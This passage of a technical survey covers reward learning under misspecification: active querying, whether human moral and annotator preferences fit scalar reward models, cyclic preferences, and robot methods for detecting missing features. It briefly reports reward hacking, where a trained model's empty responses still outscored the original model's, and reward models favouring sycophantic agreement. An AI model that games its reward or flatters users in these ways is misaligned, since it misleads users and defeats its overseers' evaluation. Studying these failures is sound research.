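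The learner's model class may still be unable to represent the reward behind these labels. Asghari and colleagues argue that their simulator, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, makes choices complex enough that the results are likely to carry over to people. But the simulator's labels leave out anything in the original human answers that its own model class could not represent. The experiment is therefore good evidence about learning a complicated reward, but weak evidence about learning from people whose answers no reward explains.

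Using the same model to supply labels and judge the results can hide a failure completely. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, the language model's responses initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The reward model that had supplied the labels still rated them above the original model's responses more than 70 percent of the time.

### Why greedy sampling can work

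Random pairs may be hard to beat because a language model's responses already vary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for the penalized objective described earlier, where a larger η means a weaker penalty. In each round, the learner fits the reward to all the preferences collected so far. It then collects a preference between one response from the language model that would be best for that fitted reward and one from the original model. The learner is greedy because it adds no margin for uncertainty to the fitted reward.

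The penalty prevents the two-option bandit trap, in which the learner stopped trying the better option. With rewards between 0 and 1, it keeps each response's probability within a factor of e^η of the original, so every response keeps some chance of appearing. This also limits how much a fit that is accurate on the original model's responses can go wrong on the trained model's. The loss in each round is at most of order η times the average squared error of the fitted reward, and that error shrinks as answers accumulate. For a class of M reward functions with effective dimension D, total regret over T rounds is at most of order

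e^η · D · log(MT).

The proof assumes realizability. Wu and colleagues also prove a version for general preferences, which may contain cycles, but it requires the true preference function to be in the class. If no function in the class is correct, the squared error need not shrink to zero. If it stays at 0.01 on the original model's responses, the same steps allow a loss of about 0.01 · η · e^η in every round, ignoring constants. This is 0.03 for η = 1 and 7.4 for η = 5. The second value exceeds the whole range of rewards, so the bound is uninformative there.

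In their simulations, which used six options, linear models that contained the truth, and η = 1, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimistic methods. The factor e^η is 2.7 at η = 1 but about 22,000 at η = 10. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) avoids an exponential factor by directing questions at the differences in reward that matter most for improving the language model, but its regret bound grows faster than √T instead of with log T.

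### A decisive experiment

A better test would use real people and vary the misfit by changing the learner's model, so that researchers would not have to invent people's values. People would see every feature of each patient, while the researchers removed some features from the model, such as the number of dependents, or added interactions between features. Each person would answer active and random questions in shuffled order, so that tiredness and changes of mind affected both sets equally. A third learner would mix a few random questions into the active ones, since random questions broke the self-confirming loop in the earlier example.

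All the learners should be tested on the same questions, drawn from the target distribution. Repeating some questions would show how often people contradict themselves, which limits how accurate any model could be. The test should also check whether predictions made with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. It should also measure how much value is lost when the learned reward is used to pick the best option from a large set, because a model can do well on average and still fail at this.

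*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), which reviews the same problem in ecology, treats repeated random baselines as the minimum standard. It reports that results for random sampling have differed by up to 13 percent between studies with the same data and settings. It also describes a common measure of savings, the number of labels an active learner needs divided by the number a random learner needs. This measure assumes that both learners eventually perform equally well. They may not if the model class is wrong, so researchers should continue the experiment until both learning curves level off and report the final errors separately.

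Detecting a small difference between active and random questioning takes many participants. If the gap in accuracy between a person's active and random fits has a standard deviation of 10 points across people, a study needs about 200 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gap of 2 points at the usual 5 percent significance level.

For language models, people would have to supply the labels, and different people would have to judge the trained model's responses. The baseline should be random pairs of responses from a model that is updated just as often. The researchers should also repeat the training at several strengths of optimization, because an error on rare responses may matter only when training makes those responses common. If misfit harms active learning as the theory describes, active questions should do better than random ones at first but worse once there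 are many answers. This reversal should come earlier as the researchers remove more of the features that people use from the reward model.

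## Evidence that human values do not fit standard reward models

Researchers have to measure how far real people's values depart from a weighted sum, unlike those of simulated people. Wrong predictions of a person's answers are weak evidence that their values depart from one, because the person may have answered carelessly or the learner may have had too few answers.

### Three tests

One test compares a model's error with how often people contradict themselves. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a question with probability 0.86 each time. Two of their answers then differ 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A perfect model would always predict the usual answer and be wrong 14 percent of the time. For any mixture of questions, the lowest possible error is between half and all of the rate at which repeated answers differ. If a model's error is already close to that minimum, a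 larger class of models can hardly improve its accuracy.

Researchers can also collect more answers and enlarge the model class. Error from too little data shrinks as answers accumulate, while error from noise and error from a model class that cannot represent the values both level off. Of those last two errors, a larger class reduces only the second.

The remaining test is to look for patterns in the residuals, which are the differences between the share of people who chose an option and the share the model predicted. Noise does not produce patterns that recur in new data.

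| Cause of the error | With more answers | With a larger model class | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Stays at the floor | Stays at the floor | No recurring pattern |
| Too few answers | Falls | Often rises | Patterns change from sample to sample |
| Reward outside the class | Levels off above the floor | Falls, given enough answers | Same pattern in new data |
| Missing context | Levels off above the floor | Stays the same | Pattern appears once researchers record the context |

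Passing these three tests does not prove that a reward is right. The person in an earlier example would pass them all, even though that person's attention favored patients with dependents and their values did not.

### Moral judgments that do not add up

Doubts about weighted sums in ethics predate RLHF. According to Keswani and colleagues (2024), Shelly Kagan argued in "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) that adding up the weights of an act's features does not always give its moral status, and that the weight of one feature can depend on the others. For instance, a promise to do something normally counts in favor of doing it, but a promise to commit murder does not. Cohen and Ahn (2016) fitted linear and non-linear models to people's answers to moral dilemmas and found that exponential functions often fit best.

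These objections have different fixes. If value depends nonlinearly on a single feature, a researcher can transform that feature. If one feature changes the weight of another, the model needs an interaction term between them. In both cases a single reward function can still describe the person, so the objections are evidence against weighted sums of the raw features but not against reward functions in general.

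Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how consistent such judgments are in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, including the same six pairs with the patients and their features in a new order. The analysis covers 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

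On questions where almost everyone agreed, people gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time. On controversial questions, Boerstler and colleagues report that people departed from their usual answer 10 to 18 percent of the time on average, but the range is 10 to 14 percent for the four questions that meet their definition of controversial. People differed widely in how consistent they were. For each controversial question in the second study, 15 to 23 people never changed their answer, while three or four gave their usual answer less than 60 percent of the time.

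People were also less consistent when a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their answers gave the two patients closer scores. The model predicts this, so changed answers in these cases do not show that the model is wrong.

Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of all possible pairs, compared with 88 percent for a simulated person who always applied the same rules without error. They took this gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But a real person with fixed weights and noisy answers would also produce models that agree less often, so a fairer baseline would include the noise measured on the repeated questions.

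### What a richer model gains on the same data

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tested whether a better model class predicts these choices more accurately. Their model first transforms each feature by a learned rule, such as a threshold, which can change depending on another feature. It then combines the results with the Bradley–Terry formula. They fitted every model separately to each of 15 people from the first study, 40 from the second, and five simulated people who followed thresholds, tallies and similar rules. They used 70 percent of the answers for fitting and the rest for testing.

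| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Learned rules with Bradley–Terry | 90% | 90% | 89% |

For real people, the learned rules scored at most one point higher than logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum. The neural network scored lower than logistic regression, which suggests that a few hundred answers per person are too few to train it well.

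The models' error is also not far above the noise in people's answers. Over all six repeated questions, people gave their usual answer 96 percent of the time in the first study and 93 percent in the second. A perfect model would therefore be wrong 4 to 7 percent of the time on those questions, while the best models were wrong about 10 percent of the time on others. The comparison is rough because the researchers picked the repeated questions by hand. The measure also makes people look more predictable than they are, because even random answers will usually favor one option by chance. In ten coin flips, for example, the more common side comes up 62 percent of the time on average.

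However, accuracy does not detect misfit well. Logistic regression predicted 85 percent of the simulated people's choices, only four percentage points less than the best model, even though no weighted sum could represent their rules. Real people could therefore also be using thresholds even when the models differ little in accuracy. Half the people in the kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues described using thresholds, and some also dropped features to simplify the decision, or gave each patient a point for every favorable attribute.

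Such rules are hard to confirm from choices, as one participant in the data of Boerstler and colleagues shows. In the model Cousins and colleagues fitted to this participant's answers, going from zero dependents to one mattered much more than going from one to two, much like the earlier example of someone who cares only whether there are any. The model also gave weight to years of life gained only for patients without dependents. Its accuracy was 78 percent, compared with 76 percent for logistic regression, but both figures varied by four or five points depending on which answers were held out.

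*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on changing preferences, from a larger study. It analyzed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, in which each patient had eight features. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6 to 20 percent of the time. A neural Bradley–Terry model fitted to each person had an error 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group (153 people) than for the most consistent group (147 people), but noise alone could explain this difference.

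Another result is harder to explain as noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted models to people's answers from one session and tested them on later sessions. For the least consistent group, the error rose with the number of questions since the session used for fitting, and the rise was significant for three of the four sessions. Random slips would not become more common as that session receded, so at least some of these people probably changed how they judged patients.

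### Fifteen million decisions about cars

The kidney studies have few answers per person, so they cannot show what happens as data grow. The Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save, has about forty million answers. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analyzed 15.2 million of them, from dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

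Their additive model has 22 weights. Twenty are for kinds of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, and the other two are penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. They compared it with a neural network that had more than 3,000 parameters.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Additive model | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts added, such as humans against animals | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts and interactions | 76.8% |
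| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The additive model did well on small samples but hardly improved as the data grew. The neural network started out worse and then overtook it, as one would expect if the true model is not additive. The last row is an approximate ceiling, and it is too high because it comes from the same answers it is tested on, so a dilemma that only one person answered counts as perfectly predictable. It also pools everyone, so the remaining error includes disagreement between people as well as individual noise.

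The residuals trace the small gain of 1.2 points to dilemmas such as those in which the car could stay in its lane and hit a person crossing illegally, or swerve and hit an animal crossing legally. In the additive model, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. For one such dilemma, the additive model predicted that 70 percent of people would choose to hit the person. Only 30 percent of the 2,541 respondents did, and the neural network predicted 27 percent. A model can therefore be nearly as accurate as possible on average and still be wrong by 40 points about a recognizable kind of case.

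Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas that the additive model predicts poorly by comparing its predictions with the neural network's instead of with the raw answers, because the largest differences from the raw answers were often misleading. In the dilemma with the largest such difference, 99 percent of 649 answers chose to kill four humans instead of four animals, compared with 11 to 26 percent in 44 similar dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this outlier to noise, but chance variation among 649 independent answers could not produce a gap that large. A fault in the data, or many answers from a few people, is more likely.

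Agrawal and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with new participants to check patterns they had found. One tested additivity directly. If values add up, putting the same adult on both sides of a dilemma should not change anyone's choice between a child and an old person. But choices did change when the child was crossing illegally. People penalized a child crossing alone less than a child crossing with an adult, perhaps because they did not hold the child responsible. The difference was significant in three of the four conditions where Agrawal and colleagues expected it, and absent in seven of the eight where they did not. In another experiment, people chose to save criminals over a dog at rates 11 to 28 percent lower than they chose to save other humans over a dog.

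These results are strong evidence against the additive model, but they do not show that a more flexible reward function would be enough. The added contrasts describe the pair of groups rather than either group alone, and the neural network takes both groups as input at once, so neither approach has to score each group separately. Some of the improvement may therefore come from dropping the scalar reward.

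### Annotators who disagree

For language models, the clearest evidence comes from datasets in which several people judge the same responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two such datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. They expressed significant preferences in both directions in 11 percent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2.

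Noise could produce disagreement rates like these. If four annotators share a view of every pair, but each independently answers against it 12 percent of the time, they will split on 40 percent of the pairs. Asking the same annotators again would show whether they repeat their answers. Zhang and colleagues instead read samples of the disputed pairs and looked for causes.

| Possible cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
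|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing and similar matters | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Annotators can disagree about a pair for several reasons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, and the pattern makes pure carelessness unlikely. But they inferred the reasons from the text without asking the annotators, and they agreed only moderately with each other about what the reasons were.

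The Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement on a single pair, for example by giving both options equal rewards when people split evenly. It can fail when several pairs are combined, as in the earlier population of three groups with different rankings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls the cause hidden context, meaning information that affects the answers but that the learner does not see, such as who is answering, what they wanted from the response, or what they believe about the system. The paper shows that fitting one reward function to such data amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

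A Borda count does not account for how much is at stake for each person. Suppose response A is worth 1 more than response B to 60 percent of people, and B is worth 5 more than A to the other 40 percent. If everyone answers without mistakes, A wins 60 percent of the votes and gets the higher reward. B is worth 1.4 more on average, but collecting more answers to the same question will not reveal this.

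Developers often discard disagreement before training by keeping only the majority's choice. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref in this way and also on every individual answer. They then measured the average predicted probability that people would choose the response the model scored higher, which is at least 50 percent by definition. With majority labels, it was 79 percent when annotators agreed and 66 percent when most of them called the pair a tie. With individual answers, it was 67 and 58 percent. Using every answer made the model less confident about both kinds of pair but not much better at separating them. Each version also predicted similar differences in reward for pairs on which annotators agreed and pairs on which they disagreed.

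### Distributional and personal models

A distributional reward model gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. When two responses have the same average reward, wide ranges signal that people disagree about them, while narrow ranges signal indifference. Zhang and colleagues found that such models improved the AUROC for telling disputed pairs from agreed ones by 0.16. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random disputed pair above a random agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The gain is substantial, but it measures how well the model detects disagreement, not how well it predicts anyone's choice.

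*Distributional Preference Learning* applied the same idea to a dataset collected for two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness. The model detected the conflict between the goals without being told which goal each comparison was for. This matters for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful response, because many of them set one goal against the other. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) measured the problem by counting how often a reward model gave the harmful response to such a prompt the higher score.

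If the missing context is who is answering, fitting each person separately should help more than a flexible shared model, and the kidney data suggest that it does. Keswani and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on answers pooled from all participants, and it made more errors than the individual models in every group. Its error was only 5 points higher for the least consistent people than for the most consistent, compared with 16 points for the individual Bradley–Terry models. Since the individual models still had fewer errors among the least consistent people, their lead among the most consistent must have been more than about 11 points.

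That is much larger than any gain from replacing the weighted sum. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of personalization, because GPT-2 read patient descriptions as text, while the individual models received the features as numbers. A cleaner test would fit one network to the pooled answers with and without a label for each person.

### Preferences that go in circles

Some patterns of choice fit no scalar reward. Suppose a person gives a kidney to whichever of two patients has waited longer, unless their waits differ by less than two years, in which case the person favors the patient with more dependents. Patient A has waited five years and has no dependents, B has waited four years and has one, and C has waited three years and has two. The person chooses B over A and C over B, but A over C. The answers contain no noise, but they form a cycle, so no assignment of rewards can reproduce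 them. Amos Tversky reported similar cycles in choices between gambles in 1969.

Noise can also produce cycles. Suppose a person has a consistent ranking but answers against it 14 percent of the time, independently for each pair. If a researcher asks about each pair of three options once, the answers will form a cycle 12 percent of the time. For someone who answers at random, the rate is 25 percent. Cycles are therefore evidence of misfit only if they occur more often than noise would produce. The best check is to repeat all three comparisons and see whether the person's usual answers form a cycle.

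Many datasets cannot show cycles in one person's preferences. In HelpSteer2, annotators score each response separately, and scores always put responses in a consistent order. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies the limits of scalar rewards using two datasets with the same restriction, one of people's joke ratings and one of people's sushi rankings. Any cycle in these data must come from pooling people who disagree.

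How often pooling produces cycles depends on the population. Dong and colleagues cite a proof by Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. Such results depend on assumptions about the rankings and the number of options. If everyone ranks three options at random, the chance of a majority cycle approaches only about 9 percent as the number of voters grows, and shared tastes can make it much lower. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that cycles appear in human judgments, but the claim that they are common in judgments of language-model responses is supported more by theory than by repeated measurements.

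Language models used as judges can also have cyclic preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains these cycles by suggesting that a model uses different rankings on different occasions, each of them consistent. Labels from a language model can therefore contain cycles even if labels from people would not.

### The cost of a single score

Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. The first is the information lost when the model's internal representation treats different responses as the same. The second is the part of the remaining votes that no scalar reward can fit. This second part can arise without a cycle, as it does with the earlier votes of 80, 80 and 60 percent.

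In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with two thirds of the vote. A representation that keeps all three apart loses no information, but the best scalar reward still predicts 50 percent for every pair, for an excess loss of 0.057 per comparison. If a coarser representation merges two of the responses, the prediction against the third is also 50 percent, because one of the merged responses gets two thirds of the vote against it and the other gets one third. The excess loss is again 0.057, but all of it now comes from the discarded information.

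They conclude that a richer representation reduces the first part of the loss and can increase the second, and in their experiments on the jokes and sushi data, the total is often lowest at an intermediate size. But if each representation keeps everything in the smaller ones, as their theory assumes, a reward fitted on the larger one need not use the extra detail, so its total loss can never be higher with unlimited data and a perfect fit. A rise at large sizes must then come from limited data or imperfect fitting. The second part is still useful because it measures how much loss would remain if the representation were perfect.

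General preference models drop the single score. Each response gets a vector, and in the simplest version, the log-odds that people choose A over B are

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁,

where (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) are the vectors of A and B. Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. If every vector has the form (r, 1), the formula becomes the difference in reward and the model is Bradley–Terry. But three vectors of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle, make each response beat the next with 70 percent of the vote. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a version with more dimensions, which can represent more complicated patterns.

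A general preference model's ability to represent cyclic preferences is useful only if the cycles are real. If they come from noise in people's answers, the model may fit patterns that disappear in new data. An evaluation on held-out human answers should therefore include repeated comparisons among three responses to the same prompt, because accuracy on unrelated pairs would hardly test this ability.

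### A taste for length or agreement

Reward models often favor long responses and responses that agree with the user. That alone does not show misspecification, because the people whose answers trained them may have the same preferences. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that annotators tend to prefer longer responses. Similarly, if people reward agreement with false claims, as in Shapira and colleagues' work on sycophancy, a reward model that does the same predicts their choices correctly. The mistake is then to treat those choices as evidence of what people would want if they knew the claims were false.

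A simple check of the residuals can also miss a real misfit. When a linear reward includes length as a feature, maximum likelihood chooses its weight so that

Σ (actual answer − predicted probability) · (difference in length) = 0

over the training data. The model is then right about length on average, whatever it gets wrong in particular cases.

Suppose people choose the longer response 80 percent of the time when they ask for an explanation and 40 percent of the time when they ask for a quick fact. If both kinds of request are equally common and the differences in length are the same, a model with one weight on length predicts 60 percent for both. The average residual is zero, but the prediction is 20 points too low for explanations and 20 points too high for quick facts. A language model trained on this reward would learn to give longer answers to both.

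Splitting the residuals by type of request would reveal this error, and a reward model whose scores depend on the type of request could correct it. But that model could not capture differences between people who make the same request. The amount of detail was the most common cause of disagreement in both of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, so a single length preference is probably wrong for many users even if it matches the average.

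### Whether a larger model would be enough

A large neural network can approximate almost any function of the text it reads. The reward models behind language models may therefore be limited less by missing features than by their use of a single score, the context that the text leaves out, and limited data.

The measured gains mostly support this view. In both the kidney and the Moral Machine data, more flexible rules were about one point more accurate than a weighted sum, while fitting a separate model to each person appears to have improved accuracy far more. The neural network needed a very large dataset to beat a weighted sum with 22 weights in one case, and did worse than a weighted sum in the other. Much of the disagreement among annotators was also about taste and unclear requests, which a larger model cannot resolve from the same text.

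The remaining errors can still do harm even if the average gain is small. The additive Moral Machine model was wrong by 40 points on some dilemmas, and a system that searches for the highest reward can end up in such cases. A model that can represent the right reward also may not learn it. Developers often train only a linear layer on top of a language model's existing features, as Pukdee and colleagues did, which makes the model class much smaller than the size of the network suggests.

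A small class of reward functions can be learned from few questions because an answer about one option also gives information about others. If the class is enlarged to contain every possible reward function, an answer about one option reveals nothing about the others. A large network can still generalize from few answers because its earlier training makes some reward functions much easier to learn than others. With a few hundred answers, it behaves much like a smaller class containing those functions. If they do not match what a person values, the network can make the same errors as a model that could never represent the right reward.

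## Noticing a missing feature and enlarging the model

A learner can start with a small model class, which takes fewer questions to learn, and enlarge it when the answers don't fit. It has to notice the misfit while it is still asking questions, and then find out what to add.

### When a person looks unreliable under every reward

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee to a table. The robot's model class has three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. This class cannot represent the reward of someone who wants the coffee kept away from their own body.

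Their method adds a reliability parameter β to the feedback model. For a choice between two options, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))).

If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and the higher it is, the more consistently they pick the option with the higher reward. Most learners fix β in advance, but this one estimates it together with the weights w. It keeps a probability for every combination of w and β and updates them after each answer:

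new probability of (w, β) ∝ old probability of (w, β) × P(answer given w and β).

If some set of weights explains the answers, the probability concentrates on those weights and a high β. If none does, the person's answers look almost random under every set of weights, so low values of β fit best. The learner flags a possible missing feature when the most probable β is below a threshold for every set of weights.

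The method requires weight vectors of a fixed length, because doubling the weights and halving β would leave every prediction unchanged. An ordinary Bradley–Terry learner lets the weights have any length, so it estimates β implicitly. If all its fitted weights are close to zero, that is the same warning sign as a low β.

Bobu and colleagues tested this on demonstrations from 12 people, who guided the arm by hand. When people were protecting the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When they were protecting their own bodies, β was low for every set of weights.

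A robot that responds to corrections while it moves has no time for the full calculation. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, estimate β from a single push:

β = k / (2(|u|² − |u*|²)).

Here u is the person's push, u* is the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for this arm. Suppose |u|² is 10. If |u*|² is 9.5, the push was efficient and β is 7. If |u*|² is 3, β is 0.5. Much of the effort then had no effect on the known features, so the person was probably trying to change something else. The less likely it is that the correction concerned a known feature, the less the robot adjusts its weights.

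In a user study, another 12 people corrected the cup's height or angle, working with both this cautious robot and one that trusted every correction fully. The cautious robot ended closer to the intended behavior when the class lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001), and the two robots performed about equally well when the class included it. Participants also reported fewer unintended changes with the cautious robot. The paper gives p = 0.0046 for this difference, but the test statistic it reports implies about 0.02.

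The cautious robot did better because it learned less from corrections it could not explain, for which it estimated a low β. However, a low β does not show what the person wanted.

### A careless person or an incomplete model

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong feedback model. In one test, people had to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot already had a feature for that distance. The best path by the robot's measure goes straight down to the table, but most people lowered the cup gradually. This made them look unreliable even though the class contained the right reward, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify that reward clearly.

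The method can also fail to notice a missing feature. With a different starting position, some of the paths people used to protect their bodies also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot inferred with high confidence that these people were protecting the laptop.

If the class is missing only part of what a person cares about, β falls only slightly. Suppose the model omits a feature that varies independently of the others, and this feature's contribution to the difference in reward has a standard deviation of 1. The fitted weights then shrink by about 15 percent. They would shrink by the same amount if the person were slightly more careless.

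Repeated questions help to separate the two explanations. Take a group of questions for which the model predicts the same probability p, and suppose this is right on average. If a person answers each question twice, independently, the two answers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² + 2V,

where V is the variance of the true probabilities within the group. If the model has captured everything predictable about the answers, V is zero. Any agreement beyond p² + (1 − p)² shows that the person is distinguishing between questions that the model treats as equivalent.

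In the earlier example, people chose the longer response 80 percent of the time for explanations and 40 percent for quick facts, while the model predicted 60 percent for both. If the model were right, two answers to the same question would match 52 percent of the time, but they actually match 60 percent of the time. A learner needs about 300 repeated questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A more extreme pattern takes fewer questions to detect. If the model predicts 50 percent and the person gives the same answer twice on each of five questions, that would happen by chance 3 percent of the time.

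A person may also repeat an answer because they remember it, so the learner should space out repeated questions and change the order of the options. Even then, a stable habit of attention produces the same consistent answers as a stable value. Consistent answers show that the model is missing something predictable, but the person has to say whether it matters to them.

### What random audit questions cost

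An active learner can reserve some questions for an audit, to catch errors that the questions it selects would miss. It draws the audit questions at random from the situations in which people will use the reward. If the misfit affects a fraction α of these situations, the probability that n random questions include none of the affected ones is (1 − α)ⁿ, or about e^(−αn). For a 95 percent chance of including at least one, the audit needs about ln(20)/α questions, or roughly 3/α.

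| Share of situations affected | Random questions for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| One in a million | 3,000,000 |

The learner also has to recognize the misfit when a question exposes it. Suppose the model always predicts a 90 percent chance of one answer, but in 1 percent of situations the person gives the other answer 90 percent of the time. Among 300 random questions, about 30 will produce a surprising answer by chance in ordinary situations, and two or three will produce one because the model is wrong about the situation.

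The learner can ask each surprising question again, and a third time if the second answer is also surprising. This takes about 38 more questions. On average, it leaves 2.2 affected questions and 0.3 ordinary ones. Because the repeats also eliminate some affected questions, the learner needs about 410 random questions, plus the repeats, for a 95 percent chance of confirming at least one affected question.

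Few people will answer that many questions. If someone answers 50 questions and five are chosen at random, the audit has a 95 percent chance of finding a misfit only if the misfit affects at least 45 percent of situations. Sixty such people would answer 300 random questions in total, but pooling their answers helps only if the model is missing the same feature for all of them.

Any audit of practical size will miss very rare exceptions. Finding none in 300 questions is evidence that α is below 1 percent, but it barely constrains the misspecification level ε, which depends on the worst option. If people then use the reward for a million decisions, up to 10,000 of them could be affected. An audit also covers only the situations it samples from, so developers who train a language model on the reward need to run another audit on the trained model's responses.

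### Teaching the robot a new feature

Importance weighting and R-IDeA can reduce the damage from unbalanced questions, but they leave the model class unchanged. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) enlarges the class. When β falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature. To teach it about the laptop, for example, the person moves the robot's arm from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance. This movement is called a feature trace, and the feature's value should fall steadily along it.

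A small neural network learns the feature from the order of the positions in each trace. A trace with 21 positions contains 210 ordered pairs, so ten such traces give 2,100 comparisons, although these are far from independent. The robot adds the new feature to its weighted sum with an initial weight of zero, then uses the original correction to adjust that weight.

Bobu and colleagues collected 20 traces for most features and 40 for the two most complex. They measured how accurately the network reproduced each feature at 10,000 test positions. In experiments with a real robot arm and a simulated user study, the resulting rewards generalized better than those a neural network learned from full demonstrations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to people who teach each feature separately before demonstrating the whole task.

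The person has to know what is missing and be able to show it. The feature must also depend on something the robot can observe, so no trace could teach the robot that the laptop belongs to a guest. The reward is still a weighted sum of features, so if one feature's importance depends on another, the person has to teach that combination as a separate feature.

### Questions about poorly taught features

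Sometimes the class contains the right feature, but the person's teaching gives little information about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that vary widely across demonstrations. If the person moves a cup past a laptop at many different distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In their model, the demonstrations depend only on the product of a feature's weight and the attention the person paid to it, so the robot cannot tell which of the two is zero. The robot therefore says which feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations.

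*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) later replaced these extra demonstrations with comparisons. Its learner keeps what it learned about well-taught features and discards its estimates for poorly taught ones. It also assumes that features a language model labels irrelevant have weights near zero. It then chooses comparisons by information gain, which leads it to select movements that differ mainly in the poorly taught features.

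In simulations of two household tasks, this learner's reward produced movements 13.0 percent better than a standard active learner's after five questions and 11.3 percent better after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8 percent, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, who answered ten questions per task, both the new starting assumptions and an explanation of what to focus on improved the result (p < 0.001 for each). The researchers told the learner which feature was poorly taught, so the study did not test whether it could identify that feature from real demonstrations.

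The explanations have a drawback. If people consider only the distance to a person, their answers do not show how much that distance matters compared with spilling the coffee. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the learner that used explanations improved at first and then got worse.

This method starts from a fixed list of features, so it does not enlarge the class. In practice it narrows the class, because the learner needs many answers to overcome its assumption that a feature is irrelevant. It may therefore serve someone with an unusual concern worse than a standard learner would.

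### Allowing for wrong answers

If a learner discards every reward that contradicts an answer, one wrong answer can eliminate the right reward. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by judging candidate rewards on batches of ten answers. If the learner allows for 20 percent false answers, it keeps the candidates whose predictions match at least eight of the ten. The candidates are neural networks, and the learner asks only about pairs on which at least five of its 16 sampled networks disagree with the others.

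The method was tested on six simulated robot tasks, using a program that ranked movements by a known reward and sometimes gave false answers. On a walking task, the method scored 459 and a standard learner scored 444 when none of the answers were false. When 30 percent were false, the method scored 417 and the standard learner scored 277. A robot that used the true reward scored 473.

The guarantee holds only if no batch contains more wrong answers than the learner allows for. In these tests the allowance matched the actual rate, but real mistakes are less evenly spread. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.2, a batch of ten contains more than two wrong answers 32 percent of the time, and one such batch permanently eliminates the true reward.

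The method also does not enlarge the class of rewards that the network can represent. Its bound on the number of questions assumes that this class contains the true reward. If it does not, but the best candidate contradicts only one or two answers in each batch, the learner treats those answers as mistakes and continues. If the learner finds no surviving candidate, the class may be wrong, the allowance for mistaken answers may be too small, or the search may have missed a candidate that survives.

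### Choosing whom to ask

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) enlarges the feedback model instead of the reward class. Teachers, the people who answer questions, each have their own reliability β and cost of being asked. At each step, the learner either acts on its current estimates or chooses a teacher to ask.

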